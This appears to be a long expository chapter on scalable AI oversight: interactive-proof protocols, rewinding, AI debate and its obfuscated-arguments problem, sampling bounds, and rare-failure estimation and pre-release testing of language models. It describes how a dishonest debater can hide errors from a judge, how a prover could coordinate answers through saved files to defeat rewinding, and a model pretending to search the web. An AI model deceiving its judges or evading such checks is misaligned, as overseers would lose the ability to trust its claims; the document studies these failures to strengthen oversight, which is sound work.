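In their simplest protocol for robust computations, the prover first lists every question to the oracle and every answer. It commits to the list by sending a short cryptographic fingerprint of it, so that it can't alter the list later. It then proves that the computation, run with these answers, gives the claimed output. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random and puts those questions to the oracle. If the claimed output is wrong, more than a fraction ε of the listed answers must be wrong, and the sample misses all of them with probability at most 1/e², or about 14%. For ε = 0.1, the verifier asks 20 questions, however long the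 list is. The fingerprint protects the verifier only against provers with limited computing power. Other versions avoid this limitation but need more work from the verifier.

Chen and colleagues argue that computations based on human judgment should be robust anyway, because people make mistakes. But this requirement excludes many "for every" claims. "The head nurse would accept all 10,701 reassignments" becomes false if one verdict changes, so ε has to be below 1/10,701. The verifier would then need more than 21,000 questions, about twice as many as there are reassignments. Chen and colleagues suggest asking several people and taking the majority, but a changed majority on one reassignment would still reverse the result. The approver can get good evidence that most reassignments are acceptable, but not that all are.

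Their other protocol allows any computation but requires the oracle to be a polynomial of low degree. The prover commits to one polynomial that encodes the questions and another that encodes the answers. The verifier compares them at one random point, which takes a single query to the oracle. False answers almost always show up at that point, for the same reason as in sum-check. A database can be extended to such a polynomial, but the approver needs a trusted source for its values at points that match no entry. Calculating such a value generally takes a pass over the whole database. Nobody knows how to extend a doctor's judgment this way.

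*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) replaces both restrictions with digital signatures. The head nurse would sign each verdict, and the prover would show that it holds 10,701 signed approvals. This works even for "all", because the prover can't forge the signature on a missing approval. The approver has to trust the nurse to sign only genuine verdicts and to keep the signing key private. The method saves the approver time, but the nurse still has to judge every reassignment.

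### Rewinding the prover

An approver who runs the AI system on their own machine can save its state, ask a question, restore the saved state and ask a different question. The system's second answer then can't depend on the first question. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) uses this to replace the cryptographic fingerprint. The prover works out a long proof but doesn't send it. To read each entry it needs, the verifier returns the prover to its state on finishing the proof and asks for that entry alone. The prover can't adapt its answer to the other questions, so it does no better than if it had written down the whole proof beforehand.

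The guarantee holds against provers of unlimited computing power, but only if the approver can rewind everything. If the system can save information in a file or on a server, it can coordinate its answers. An approver who reaches the system only through a company's website can't rewind it.

Rewinding also lets a single prover prove more claims. Guan and colleagues show that a rewindable prover is as powerful as several provers who can't communicate with each other. By an older theorem, such a group can prove every claim in a class that contains EXPTIME. Without an oracle, this class includes claims about games with no limit on the number of turns, although the honest prover may need exponential time.

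For robust computations with an oracle, the new protocol needs about 1/ε oracle queries, and the honest prover's time grows in proportion to the size of the computation. Guan and colleagues tested it with images of handwritten digits. Their oracle is a small classifier that guesses the digit from six visible pixels and is right 59.4% of the time. The computation gives the classifier many random sets of six pixels from one image and outputs whether a majority of its guesses match a given digit. They used 50 images and allowed an error of 2^−40. The table gives medians, with times as multiples of the time needed to run the computation directly.

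| Oracle calls in the computation | Verifier's oracle queries | Verifier's time | Prover's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^8 (256) | 76 | 6,976 | 4,809 |
| 2^16 (about 66,000) | 76 | 46 | 117 |
| 2^22 (about 4.2 million) | 76 | 1.2 | 61 |
| 2^26 (about 67 million) | 80 | 0.12 | 59 |

The median number of queries stayed between 74 and 80 over all the sizes tested. It hardly changed because it depends on ε, which was about 0.31 throughout, and 0.69^77 is already below 2^−41. The verifier saves time only above about seven million calls. Each call here was a lookup in a table of precomputed answers, so the threshold would be much lower with a slower oracle.

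Guan and colleagues point out that their test computations don't need the protocol. The verifier could find out whether a majority of guesses match a digit without a prover, by sampling about as many guesses as it queries now. The protocol becomes useful when the computation processes the answers further or uses earlier answers to choose later questions, as when an auditor's verdict on one invoice determines which invoice to open next. Guan and colleagues also selected images for which the computation was robust, and didn't count the work of saving and restoring the prover's state. The prover was an ordinary program, so the experiment doesn't show how well a language model could act as the prover.

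In these protocols, the honest prover knows the oracle's answer to every question in the computation. A human oracle will not answer 67 million questions, so an AI prover would have to predict most of the answers. If it predicts 99% of them correctly, a verifier that checks a sample of 76 and rejects at the first mistake will turn away an honest prover more than half the time. Tolerating a few mistakes would solve this, but the verifier would then have to ask more questions to keep the same protection against a dishonest prover.

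## Setting two provers against each other: debate

When a hospital's program claimed that the head nurse would accept all 10,701 reassignments, an approver with a single prover needed to ask the nurse more than 21,000 questions to check the claim. A second prover, trying to show that the claim is false, can reduce this to one question by naming a reassignment that the nurse would reject.

That claim has only one "for every". A debate handles claims with more quantifiers by dividing the choices between two provers. The proponent makes the "there exists" choices, the critic makes the "for every" choices, and a judge looks at the final position and names the winner. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems to play this game against each other, with a person as the judge.

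In a debate, a critic can point to a flaw that has no short proof without having to prove it. Consider the false claim "for all x1, x2 there is a y with (x1 or y) and (x2 or not y)". The critic names x = 00, and the proponent must answer with a y. The judge tests only that y, even in a larger claim where y has 60 bits. A failed answer doesn't prove that every y fails, and it is strong evidence of that only if the proponent would have found a working y had there been one.

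### The ladder of judging tasks

Irving and colleagues rank judging tasks by the number of moves before the judge decides.

| Moves | What the judge relies on | Questions the judge can settle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | their own answer | P |
| 1 | an answer with evidence | NP |
| 2 | an answer, and a flaw that a critic points out | Σ2 |
| 3 | the same, and a flaw in the critic's objection | Σ3 |
| polynomially many | a full debate | PSPACE |

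The last row assumes that both sides play optimally. It restates the result that deciding quantified Boolean formulas is PSPACE-complete, with the judge's test replacing the formula inside the quantifiers.

Irving and colleagues give an example in which two systems recommend a holiday. One suggests Alaska and the other Bali, which is warmer. The first replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an express service takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped as soon as they felt sure could have picked the wrong place after any of these statements. The debate should therefore continue until one side has nothing to add that might change the judge's mind.

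A debate can be short because it follows a single line of argument. If the first system switched its answer from Alaska to Hawaii, it would lose, because it would be conceding that Bali is better than Alaska. The judge never hears most of the arguments about holidays and has to trust that each side chose its best one.

### Fourteen rounds instead of 357 hours

Suppose the program now claims that the nurse would accept exactly 9,215 of the 10,701 reassignments, when the true number is 9,214. The program hasn't listed which ones, so the critic can't refute the claim by naming a single reassignment.

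The proponent splits the numbered list in half and gives a count for each part, say 4,610 and 4,605. The approver checks that these add up to 9,215. Since the total is wrong, at least one count must be wrong, and the critic picks a wrong one. The proponent then splits that part, and so on.

| Round | Part that the critic picks | Proponent's count | True count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,351 to 10,701 | 4,605 | 4,604 |
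| 2 | 8,026 to 10,701 | 2,305 | 2,304 |
| 3 | 8,026 to 9,363 | 1,150 | 1,149 |
| ... | ... | ... | ... |
| 14 | 8,585 | 1 | 0 |

After 14 rounds, the two sides disagree about one reassignment. The approver has done 14 additions and now asks the nurse to judge number 8,585, which takes two minutes. Judging the whole list would have taken the nurse about 357 hours. If the original count had been right, the proponent could have given correct counts throughout, and the critic would have lost whichever parts it picked.

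The midpoint game settles disputes about long computations in the same way, as long as the critic has run the program and can tell which half is wrong. Unlike sum-check, the game relativizes, because the judge only has to ask the oracle the last question.

Debate makes the judge's job easier by giving the critic more work. To pick the right half, the critic has to know the correct counts, which here means predicting thousands of the nurse's verdicts. With 2^60 entries instead of 10,701, an honest debater might have to do exponential work. Irving and colleagues allow for this by giving the debaters unlimited computing power.

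### Optimal play and trained systems

In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, applied the same analysis to other ways of training AI systems. For each one, he asked which problems a polynomial-time judge could settle if the systems played optimally.

| Proposal | Class reached |
|---|---|
| the system imitates a person | P |
| debate | PSPACE |
| amplification, in which a person answers a question by giving parts of it to copies of the system | PSPACE, later raised to EXPTIME |
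| market making, in which one system predicts the judge's final opinion and another tries to change it | EXPTIME |
| debate with cross-examination, in which each side can question isolated copies of the other | NEXP |

(NEXP is like NP, but with exponentially long certificates.) Every entry is a lower bound, so a proposal's place in the table may reflect only how hard somebody has looked for a proof. Hubinger's follow-up, *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, for example, moved amplification up the table without changing the proposal.

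One objection is that no trained system will play optimally, and if PSPACE-complete problems are as hard as theorists believe, no real system can do so in a general debate. A proof about optimal players then doesn't establish whether weaker players would be honest. Hubinger notes that without optimal play, debate works only for problems whose answers the judge could verify anyway. A high complexity class could even count against a proposal, because it means the ideal players in the proof are further from anything training can produce.

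Irving and colleagues called their results analogies. They hoped that players close to optimal would also try to be honest, but said they had no solid argument for this. The class shows an approver how complex a claim the format could settle with ideal players, but not how much to trust a particular system that has just won a debate.

### Making honesty affordable

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) requires the honest side to win with polynomial work, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. In its simplest protocol, which uses cross-examination, the proponent writes out a full record of the computation, the critic names one step it considers wrong, and the judge checks that step.

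Suppose the computation takes T steps and each question to the human oracle is l bits long. The honest side's work then provably grows like T · log T, and the judge's time like l · log T. The number of questions for the human stays constant as T grows. The critic can win because it has the whole record and enough time to check every line.

This assumes that the person always gives the same answer to the same question. If answers vary, a dishonest proponent could make every step look plausible and still reach a very unlikely result by choosing each random outcome in its favor. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore let neither side choose the outcomes. At each step, the proponent states the probability p that the next bit is 1. Isolated copies of the two debaters each supply a random number between 0 and 1, and the protocol adds the two numbers and drops the whole-number part. The bit is 1 if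 the result is at most p. Neither side can control the result as long as the other picks its number at random.

The critic can stop the debate at any step where it thinks p is wrong. In one of their examples, a system reviews studies of caffeine and learning, and claims that three quarters of people would say a certain study has a clear methodological flaw. If the critic disputes this, the judge asks a sample of people and compares the fraction who say so with 3/4.

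A sample can't detect very small errors in p, so the theorem needs a stability condition. Let M be the computation, and let O and O′ be two oracles with slightly different probabilities. M is K-Lipschitz at O if, for every O′ and every input,

|P(M accepts with O) − P(M accepts with O′)| < K · (largest difference between the two oracles' probabilities for any question).

Suppose the nurse accepts each of the 10,701 reassignments with probability 99.99%, and the proponent claims 100%. The approver would need tens of thousands of verdicts on a single reassignment to notice the difference, yet the chance that she accepts all of them is about 34%. K is at least 10,701 when she is certain to accept each one, so this method works badly for a claim about "all". A claim that she accepts a clear majority can be much more stable.

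The number of human judgments grows like K², so the protocol saves effort only if K is much smaller than the square root of T. "A constant number of questions" can also be a large number. With the constants in the published protocol, the judge would collect about 20 million verdicts even for K = 1. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved the theorem in Lean with different constants, and anyone using the protocol could probably reduce them.

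The proponent also has to write out an argument in enough detail that a person with enough time could check all of it. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, such an argument can be too long for an AI system to produce even when the system's own computation is short. The alternative is to expand only the disputed parts, as the halving method does, but then the honest side may not know where to look for the flaw.

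### An error that nobody can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano reported the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020 after testing debate with people as debaters and judges. A dishonest debater builds a long argument with a few errors in it, and neither side can find them.

Their simplest illustration is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A fast test proves that it isn't prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime and offers two statements: it has no factor below some number X, and it has no factor from X upwards (apart from itself). The honest critic knows that at least one statement is false but not which. If the critic could pick a false statement every time the range was split, it could factor the number. If it guesses, it soon ends up in a range without factors, where the dishonest debater's statement is true.

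A judge could learn to distrust this argument, since searching for factors is an odd way to test for primes. Barnes and Christiano found less suspicious versions for every physics question they studied. The dishonest debater picks a relevant statement that is about 50% likely to be true if their answer is wrong, and argues that it supports the answer. After several such steps, the debater has probably assumed enough false statements to defend almost anything.

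The judge can't simply reject long arguments, because honest ones may be long too. In one honest example, the argument had about 30 parts, with less than half of it written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident in a part to side with the honest debater. Almost every step the judge checks will be correct, whether the argument is honest or dishonest. One debater says an error is unlikely, and the other says there must be one somewhere.

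Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters have only polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA, which are roughly those with an argument that the debaters could write out and check in full. This is a big step down from PSPACE and excludes much of what experts know. For example, a doctor may be rightly 90% sure of a diagnosis from long experience but unable to write an argument that a layperson could check line by line.

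### Betting on the steps

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that the honest critic doesn't have to find the error. One side, the prover, splits a claim into q subclaims. The other, the estimator, estimates the probability that the subclaims are true, separately and in combination. The prover then picks a subclaim whose estimate it considers wrong and says whether that estimate is too high or too low. The debate continues with that subclaim, and a person judges the last subclaim.

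Suppose the prover splits a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither side can tell which. The estimator answers that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be it. This implies that the main claim is false, although each subclaim has a 90% chance of being true. The prover then has to attack one of these probabilities. It will probably pick a true subclaim, for which 90% was only ten percentage points too low, so it gains little.

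An honest prover has to gain more than that. The rewards grow each round, so that it comes out ahead if it eventually catches the estimator in a serious error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that this works under two assumptions:

- The prover can correctly answer every subclaim that might come up.
- The argument is ρ-stable. If each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion drawn from the answers is wrong with probability at most ρ · ε.

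If a conclusion requires all ten subclaims to be true, ρ is 10, because ten separate 1% risks can add up to 10%. Now suppose nine studies tested a drug, six found that it works, and the conclusion follows the majority. At least two of the six would have to be wrong to reverse the conclusion, so ρ is only 3.

The protocol helps most when ρ is much smaller than q, which requires some redundancy among the subclaims. But the bound on the estimator's work contains the factor 2^(3q), which is about 134 million for q = 9 subclaims. Training also becomes harder as the argument gets deeper. With ρ = 3 and five levels, getting a useful training signal may take around 3^5 = 243 debates.

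An honest estimator does well on average even when the prover's argument is unstable. True but unstable arguments therefore lose along with false ones. For an approver, rejecting a true argument is safer than accepting a false one. A long mathematical proof may be unstable, since one wrong step can ruin it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could be required to prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and debate only the less precise ones.

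The theorem shows that a good estimator of limited size exists, but it doesn't show that training will find it. The proof constructs the estimator by repeatedly correcting it against the true answers, and computing those answers could take exponential time. The guarantee also holds only on average over questions, so the judge can still be wrong about any particular one. The July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which defined stability differently. An approver who relies on this result should use the corrected definition.

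### How much of the debate the judge reads

In *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions*, Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995) prove that a judge who tosses O(log n) coins and reads a constant number of bits of a debate can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE, if the two sides play well. They compare the judge to a voter who is too busy to follow a debate and hears only a few random sound bites.

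A judge who reads only a few random bits of a debate would normally miss a decisive mistake. In this format, both sides write their moves in an error-correcting code, which makes the encodings of any two different moves differ in many places. At the end, the proponent adds a coded proof that an ordinary judge would have ruled in its favour (or that the critic failed to encode a move properly). A false proof has errors in so many places that random checks will probably find one.

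Drucker later shortened these debates in *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates*. If a circuit with s gates defines the ordinary debate, the checkable version needs about s bits, up to logarithmic factors. But the construction by Condon and colleagues depends on the PCP theorem, which concerns proofs that a checker can verify by reading a few bits. Like IP = PSPACE, the theorem fails for some oracles, so the construction doesn't extend to a debate that depends on human judgment.

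In *Debate is efficient with your time* (February 2026), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues measure the reading differently. They count every bit the judge reads, including bits of the question itself, and the judge uses no randomness. They prove that O(log n) bits are enough for exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with a polynomial-length hint that depends only on the input's length.

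To get such a short debate, they apply cross-examination to the judge's own work. Suppose that after an ordinary debate, the judge would run a test with m gates. One debater writes down the output of every gate, and the other points to a gate where the output is wrong. The judge reads the gate's number, which takes log₂ m bits, and then the gate's output and its two inputs. The total is

log₂ m + 3.

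For an input of a million bits, the paper gives about 20 as the number of bits the judge reads. This is the minimum when the answer depends on every input bit, because a judge who reads 19 bits can reach fewer than 2^19 different positions, about half a million. If the judge's test has a trillion gates, the formula still gives only 43 bits.

The count leaves out most of the other work in the debate. One debater has to write a trillion entries, and both may need unlimited computing power. Reading 43 bits is quick only if the judge understands what they mean. The paper leaves open how the count changes when the debaters have limited computing power or the judge has to consult people about their values.

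### Debates with real judges

In the first experiment with debate, Irving and colleagues used as the judge a program that had to recognize a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. Two other programs saw the whole image and took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The honest side won 88.9% of the debates when the liar had to name its digit in advance, but only 74.4% when any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar. An approver who sets up a debate should therefore make both sides commit to their answers before it starts.

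Later experiments mostly used language models as both debaters and judges. The prover-estimator paper cites studies from 2023 and 2024 that found some signs that debate makes judges more accurate on standard datasets. These results are weak evidence about human judges, who have different weaknesses. People tend to accept arguments for what they already believe. One refuted point should be enough to lose a debate, but people may keep believing the debater if their most vivid point survives. As of February 2026, it was still unknown whether debates between real language models could be judged with as little reading as the theory predicts.

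Irving and colleagues suggest several checks that an approver can use on a particular debate system:

- Assign one side to lie, on questions whose answers the approver knows, and count how often the honest side wins.
- Ask the judge for an opinion after every statement. If the last statements still change it, the debate was too short.
- Run each debate twice, with a different side speaking first each time.
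- Make sure the debaters are about equally strong, for example by using the same model for both. A much stronger liar may win with claims that its opponent can't refute.

A debate can do harm even when the honest side wins. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) warns that debaters who are honest and follow the rules may still disclose information they shouldn't. In a debate about a roster, for instance, one side could win by quoting Ann's medical file to show that she will be absent. The approver should keep such files from the debaters unless the judge is allowed to see them.

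## Replacing "for every" with random samples

An approver who has no proof and no second AI system to look for flaws can still test the claim on random challenges. This changes the claim from "every challenge has a response" to "a challenge drawn from this distribution has a response with probability at least 1 − p", and the approver has to choose the distribution and the largest acceptable p.

### How much a clean run of tests proves

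Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of the challenges, and the approver draws n of them independently. The chance of seeing no failure is

(1 − p)^n ≤ e^(−pn),

which is at most 5% once pn reaches ln 20, or about 3. So after n tests without a failure, the approver can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most

3/n.

If the true failure rate were above this limit, a run with no failures would happen less than one time in 20. The limit rises to about 4.7/n with one failure in n tests, and to about 17/n with ten.

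A million clean tests therefore allow a failure rate as high as 3 in a million, or 3,000 failures a day at a billion daily uses. To bring the limit down to one failure a day, the approver would need three billion clean tests. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) notes that multiplying a failure rate by the number of uses is only a first approximation, because it leaves out correlated failures and adversaries.

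The most serious limit of random sampling is that an adversary can deliberately bring about a rare bad case. Suppose a large hospital has 40 part-time staff, any combination of whom may be away, which gives 2^40 (about a trillion) patterns of absence. In exactly one of them, nobody can fill some post. If the approver tests 3,000 random patterns, the chance of hitting the bad one is about 3 in a billion. If all of them pass, the approver can correctly conclude that at most one pattern in 1,000 is bad, but that would still allow a billion bad patterns. If every pattern is equally likely each day, the bad one comes up about once in three billion years, but someone who can persuade the right people to stay at home can make it happen tomorrow.

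Sampling also takes many checks to confirm that no bad pattern exists. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) considers a conference schedule that must meet J requirements. If the schedule breaks at least one, checking a random requirement exposes a flaw with probability at least 1/J, however the AI system that wrote the schedule defends it. But if only one requirement is broken, checking k different requirements at random finds the flaw with probability k/J, so a 95% chance of finding it requires checking 95% of the requirements.

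### Finding a response for each sample

When a "there exists" follows the "for every" in a claim, testing a sampled challenge also requires searching for a response. A response that passes the inner check shows that the claim holds for that challenge, but a failed search is inconclusive because it may have missed a valid response.

| Error | Effect on the apparent failure rate | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
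| bad challenges exist, but the sample contains none | too low | more samples, or samples aimed at likely failures |
| a response exists, but the search misses it | too high | a stronger search, or a proof that no response exists |

A weak search can make the failure rate look much higher than it is. Suppose that 10 out of 10,000 sampled challenges have no response, and a program finds an existing response 98% of the time. It misses about 200, so the approver sees about 210 failures, a rate of 2.1% instead of 0.1%. If a second program finds responses for 90% of the 200, about 30 failures remain, and the approver still can't tell which ten are real. For some claims, a failed search can come with a proof that no response exists. For example, if each person can fill only one post, a group of posts with fewer qualified people than posts proves that they can't all be filled.

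Missed responses can lead the approver to reject a true claim, but they don't make a false one look better. If the approver counts every failed search as a bad challenge, the resulting upper limit on the failure rate is still valid. If the hospital will use this same program to write its rosters, 2.1% is the right figure anyway.

The effect reverses when a successful search counts against the claim. Suppose a company claims that its chatbot never gives a harmful answer to any request on a list. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so each request has many possible answers, and testers often look at only one. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five small models. When Llama-3.1-8B always picked its most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered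 each request 10,000 times with random choices, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests.

Another AI model judged these answers. If it flagged one in every 10,000 harmless answers, it would flag 63% of the requests by mistake. But the same judge flagged only 17.9% of the requests for another model, Olmo-3-7B, so such mistakes probably don't explain most of the 74%.

### When a sample supports a stronger conclusion

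Some conclusions hold despite a small fraction of errors. Robust computations have this property, and a single prover can prove them with few questions to an oracle. Suppose an election count gives one candidate 55% of the ballots and her rival 45%. She could have lost only if at least 5% of the ballots are in the wrong pile. If an auditor checks 60 random ballots and finds no mistake, he can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% are wrong, and therefore that the leading candidate won. Sixty checks are enough however many ballots were cast.

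Other tests, like sum-check, make a single error show up in many of the possible questions. To check that AB = C for matrices A, B and C, Freivalds' method picks a random list r of 0s and 1s and compares A(Br) with Cr. If even one entry of C is wrong, at least half of all such lists reveal it, so five rounds catch a wrong product with probability at least 31/32. Zhang and colleagues use this method to show how small checks can help human reviewers. Under their assumptions about how demanding each step is, a person can reliably do five such checks but not the full multiplication with the same total effort.

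The scenario approach, which Calafiore and Campi introduced in 2005, allows a different kind of conclusion for convex problems. Suppose a health service must decide how much saline to store at each of ten hospitals so that lorries of limited capacity can move enough to where patients need it, whatever the demand in a given week. The claim that this is possible has the form "there are ten stock levels such that for every pattern of demand there is a delivery plan". The service draws N random patterns and computes the cheapest stocks that work for all of them. If every limit is linear and the quantities are divisible, a linear program either finds a delivery plan for each pattern or proves that none exists.

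The service chose the stocks to fit the sample, so their success on the sample is no evidence about next week. But in a convex problem with ten variables, at most ten of the sampled patterns determine the solution, and removing any of the others leaves it unchanged. Now add next week's demand to the sample. The old stocks can fail next week only if that week is one of the ten or fewer patterns that determine the solution for all N + 1. Since the patterns come from the same distribution, next week is no more likely than any other to be one of them. Averaged over samples, the chance of failure is therefore at most

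10/(N + 1),

or 1% for 999 patterns.

An unlucky sample can give a worse result than this average. With Calafiore and Campi's original bound, the service needs 19,999 patterns to be 95% confident of a failure rate of at most 1%. Campi and Garatti proved a much better bound in 2008. For d variables, the probability that the failure rate exceeds ε is at most

the sum over i from 0 to d − 1 of C(N, i) · ε^i · (1 − ε)^(N − i),

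where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i items out of N. This is the chance of seeing fewer than d failures in N tests when the failure rate is ε. For ten hospitals and ε = 1%, about 1,570 patterns are enough for 95% confidence, and about 3,300 reduce the risk of a misleading sample to one in a million. With a single variable, the formula gives the familiar 3/N again.

*Sequential Randomized Algorithms for Convex Optimization in the Presence of Uncertainty* (2013) lists the assumptions: independent draws from one distribution, convexity, and a sampled problem that always has exactly one solution. Planners can also discard a few awkward samples after seeing them. This makes the plan cheaper, but *Randomized Solutions to Convex Programs with Multiple Chance Constraints* (2012) notes that discarding samples requires more data.

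If the saline comes in whole pallets, the problem is no longer convex, and more than ten patterns may determine the solution. The approver can then count the possible plans instead. If a plan takes b bits to write down, there are at most 2^b plans, and

(0.69 · b + 3)/ε

samples give 95% confidence that no plan with a failure rate above ε passes them all. For ten stock levels of ten bits each and ε = 1%, that is about 7,200 patterns.

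### One random round and many

The complexity class AM, which László Babai introduced in 1985, replaces "for every" with a random challenge. The verifier, Arthur, sends a random string x, and the prover, Merlin, replies with a string y. A polynomial-time test then decides whether Arthur accepts. If the claim is true, at least two thirds of the possible x have a y that passes the test, and if it is false, at most one third do. The model assumes that Merlin finds a passing y whenever one exists, so it doesn't account for errors made by a prover that searches poorly.

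AM contains NP and lies inside Π2. Many theorists believe that AM equals NP, in which case these claims would have certificates. One reason is that for each input length, some fixed list of polynomially many challenges can replace Arthur's random ones for every input, though the difficulty is finding that list. The gap between one third and two thirds is essential, because a claim with a single bad challenge out of 2^40 counts as true here.

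Babai showed that adding any fixed number of random rounds gives AM again, so there are no levels like those of the polynomial hierarchy. With polynomially many random rounds, the class becomes PSPACE, as it does for games against nature. Replacing an adaptive adversary's moves with coin tosses therefore doesn't make it easy to find out how well the best possible responder would do. But testing a fixed policy this way is easy, because the approver can play n games and apply the 3/n rule.

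### Rare failures in language models

Plain sampling requires many runs when failures are rare. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that estimating a failure rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate takes about ten million runs.

Importance sampling reduces the number of tests needed by testing inputs that are likely to fail more often, then correcting for the difference. If P(x) is the probability of input x in normal use and Q(x) its probability in the test, each failure counts P(x)/Q(x) instead of 1. Suppose one request in 10,000 is about leap years, and a model gets 30% of those wrong. In 10,000 ordinary tests, the approver would see about one leap-year request. If the approver tests 1,000 leap-year requests instead and finds 300 failures, leap years contribute 0.3/10,000, or 3 failures per 100,000 requests. The estimate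 of the overall failure rate is too low if the model also fails on requests that the test rarely includes.

Kim and colleagues found such clusters in school mathematics problems with changeable names and numbers. In one problem about juggling balls, 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. Their method learns which values cause failures and tests those more often. In the best case, it needed 156 times fewer runs than plain sampling. On another problem, two models failed 0.025% and 0.061% of the time. A test of 1,000 questions would most likely show no failures for either.

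Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, had studied far rarer events in much smaller models. They estimated how often a random input makes a particular word or word fragment the model's top choice, for probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They allowed each method 65,536 runs of the model and checked its estimates against about four billion random samples. Importance sampling did best, but it has to find inputs that trigger the output. They therefore also tried extrapolating from the model's internal activity, which can give an estimate without finding any such input.

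For the rarest outputs, importance sampling often finds no trigger and returns an estimate of zero. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, reduce this problem with splitting, which approaches a rare event in stages. If each stage keeps the most extreme tenth of the cases and generates variations on them, five stages reach events with a probability of one in 100,000. Their method often did best when overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally. When underestimates were penalized much more, an older method that tends to overestimate could do better. An approver worried about disasters should usually prefer overestimates.

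Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, apply splitting to models that they can only query, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They look for prompts that cause extremely long answers, and need as few as 200 queries to estimate a probability. But they generate the prompts from random numbers using another model's vocabulary, and warn that the results don't show how often such answers occur in real use.

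A test can also be used to forecast failures that it is too small to contain. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure the probability p that each test query produces a certain harmful output, even if that probability is tiny. They convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores:

log(1/n) = a · ψ(n) + b.

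Here ψ(n) is the score that one query in n exceeds. Extending the line predicts the worst score in a much larger set of queries. From 900 queries seeking dangerous chemical or biological information, Jones and colleagues forecast the risk for 90,000, and 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method assumes that test queries and real ones come from the same distribution, and they didn't test it on attackers who adapt to the model's answers.

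### Sampled tests before a release

*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how OpenAI tests a new model on random samples of real conversations. OpenAI removes the old model's last answer from a conversation, has the new model write another, and counts how often the new answers show some kind of misbehaviour. OpenAI says the results have already informed deployment decisions, but that the method can't measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages.

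In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.3 million conversations with four models. They predicted the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4 before looking at the real rates. According to OpenAI, the typical error across the models was a factor of 1.5. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for using a browser as a calculator while pretending to search the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences between the simulated and real environments.

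On the score chosen in advance, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming no change from the previous model. They were better for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by at least half.

Unknown kinds of misbehaviour are harder to rule out. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would detect any new kind that appeared at least ten times in a sample, and allowed for up to ten new kinds. With about 700,000 responses sampled after GPT-5.4's release, they could rule out only new kinds with a rate above 2.86 per 100,000. This limit is roughly 20/n instead of 3/n. A new kind just below it could still occur more than 28,000 times in a billion responses. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

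OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally can't get samples of real conversations. Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, as a substitute. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, which is still small enough to tell common failures from rare ones.

### What breaks the bound

The 3/n rule assumes that the approver fixes the number of tests in advance and runs them only once. Suppose a model fails 3 times in a million uses, and its maker repeats a million-test trial until one is clean. The maker will get a clean trial after about 20 attempts, and may report only that one. Zhang and colleagues' protocol prevents this by permanently rejecting a claim as soon as one check fails. Its stopping rule also keeps the risk of ever accepting a false claim below a set level, however the dialogue unfolds.

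Using the same tests to choose between versions also weakens the bound. If the maker runs 1,000 finished versions on n tests and submits one that passes them all, the limit is about 9.9/n. If engineers fix each failure and rerun the same tests, no such formula applies, because the new version may handle only those inputs. The approver needs fresh tests for the final version.

The mix of inputs can also change after the tests. If no input becomes more than K times as likely as it was in the tests, the failure rate grows by at most a factor of K. In the leap-year example, if the share of leap-year requests rises from one in 10,000 to one in 100, they cause 300 failures per 100,000 requests instead of 3. If an adversary can choose the one bad absence pattern every time, K is 2^40 and the bound is useless. Williams and colleagues list more ordinary causes of change, such as new tools, world events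 and the seasons, and suggest sampling the most recent conversations.

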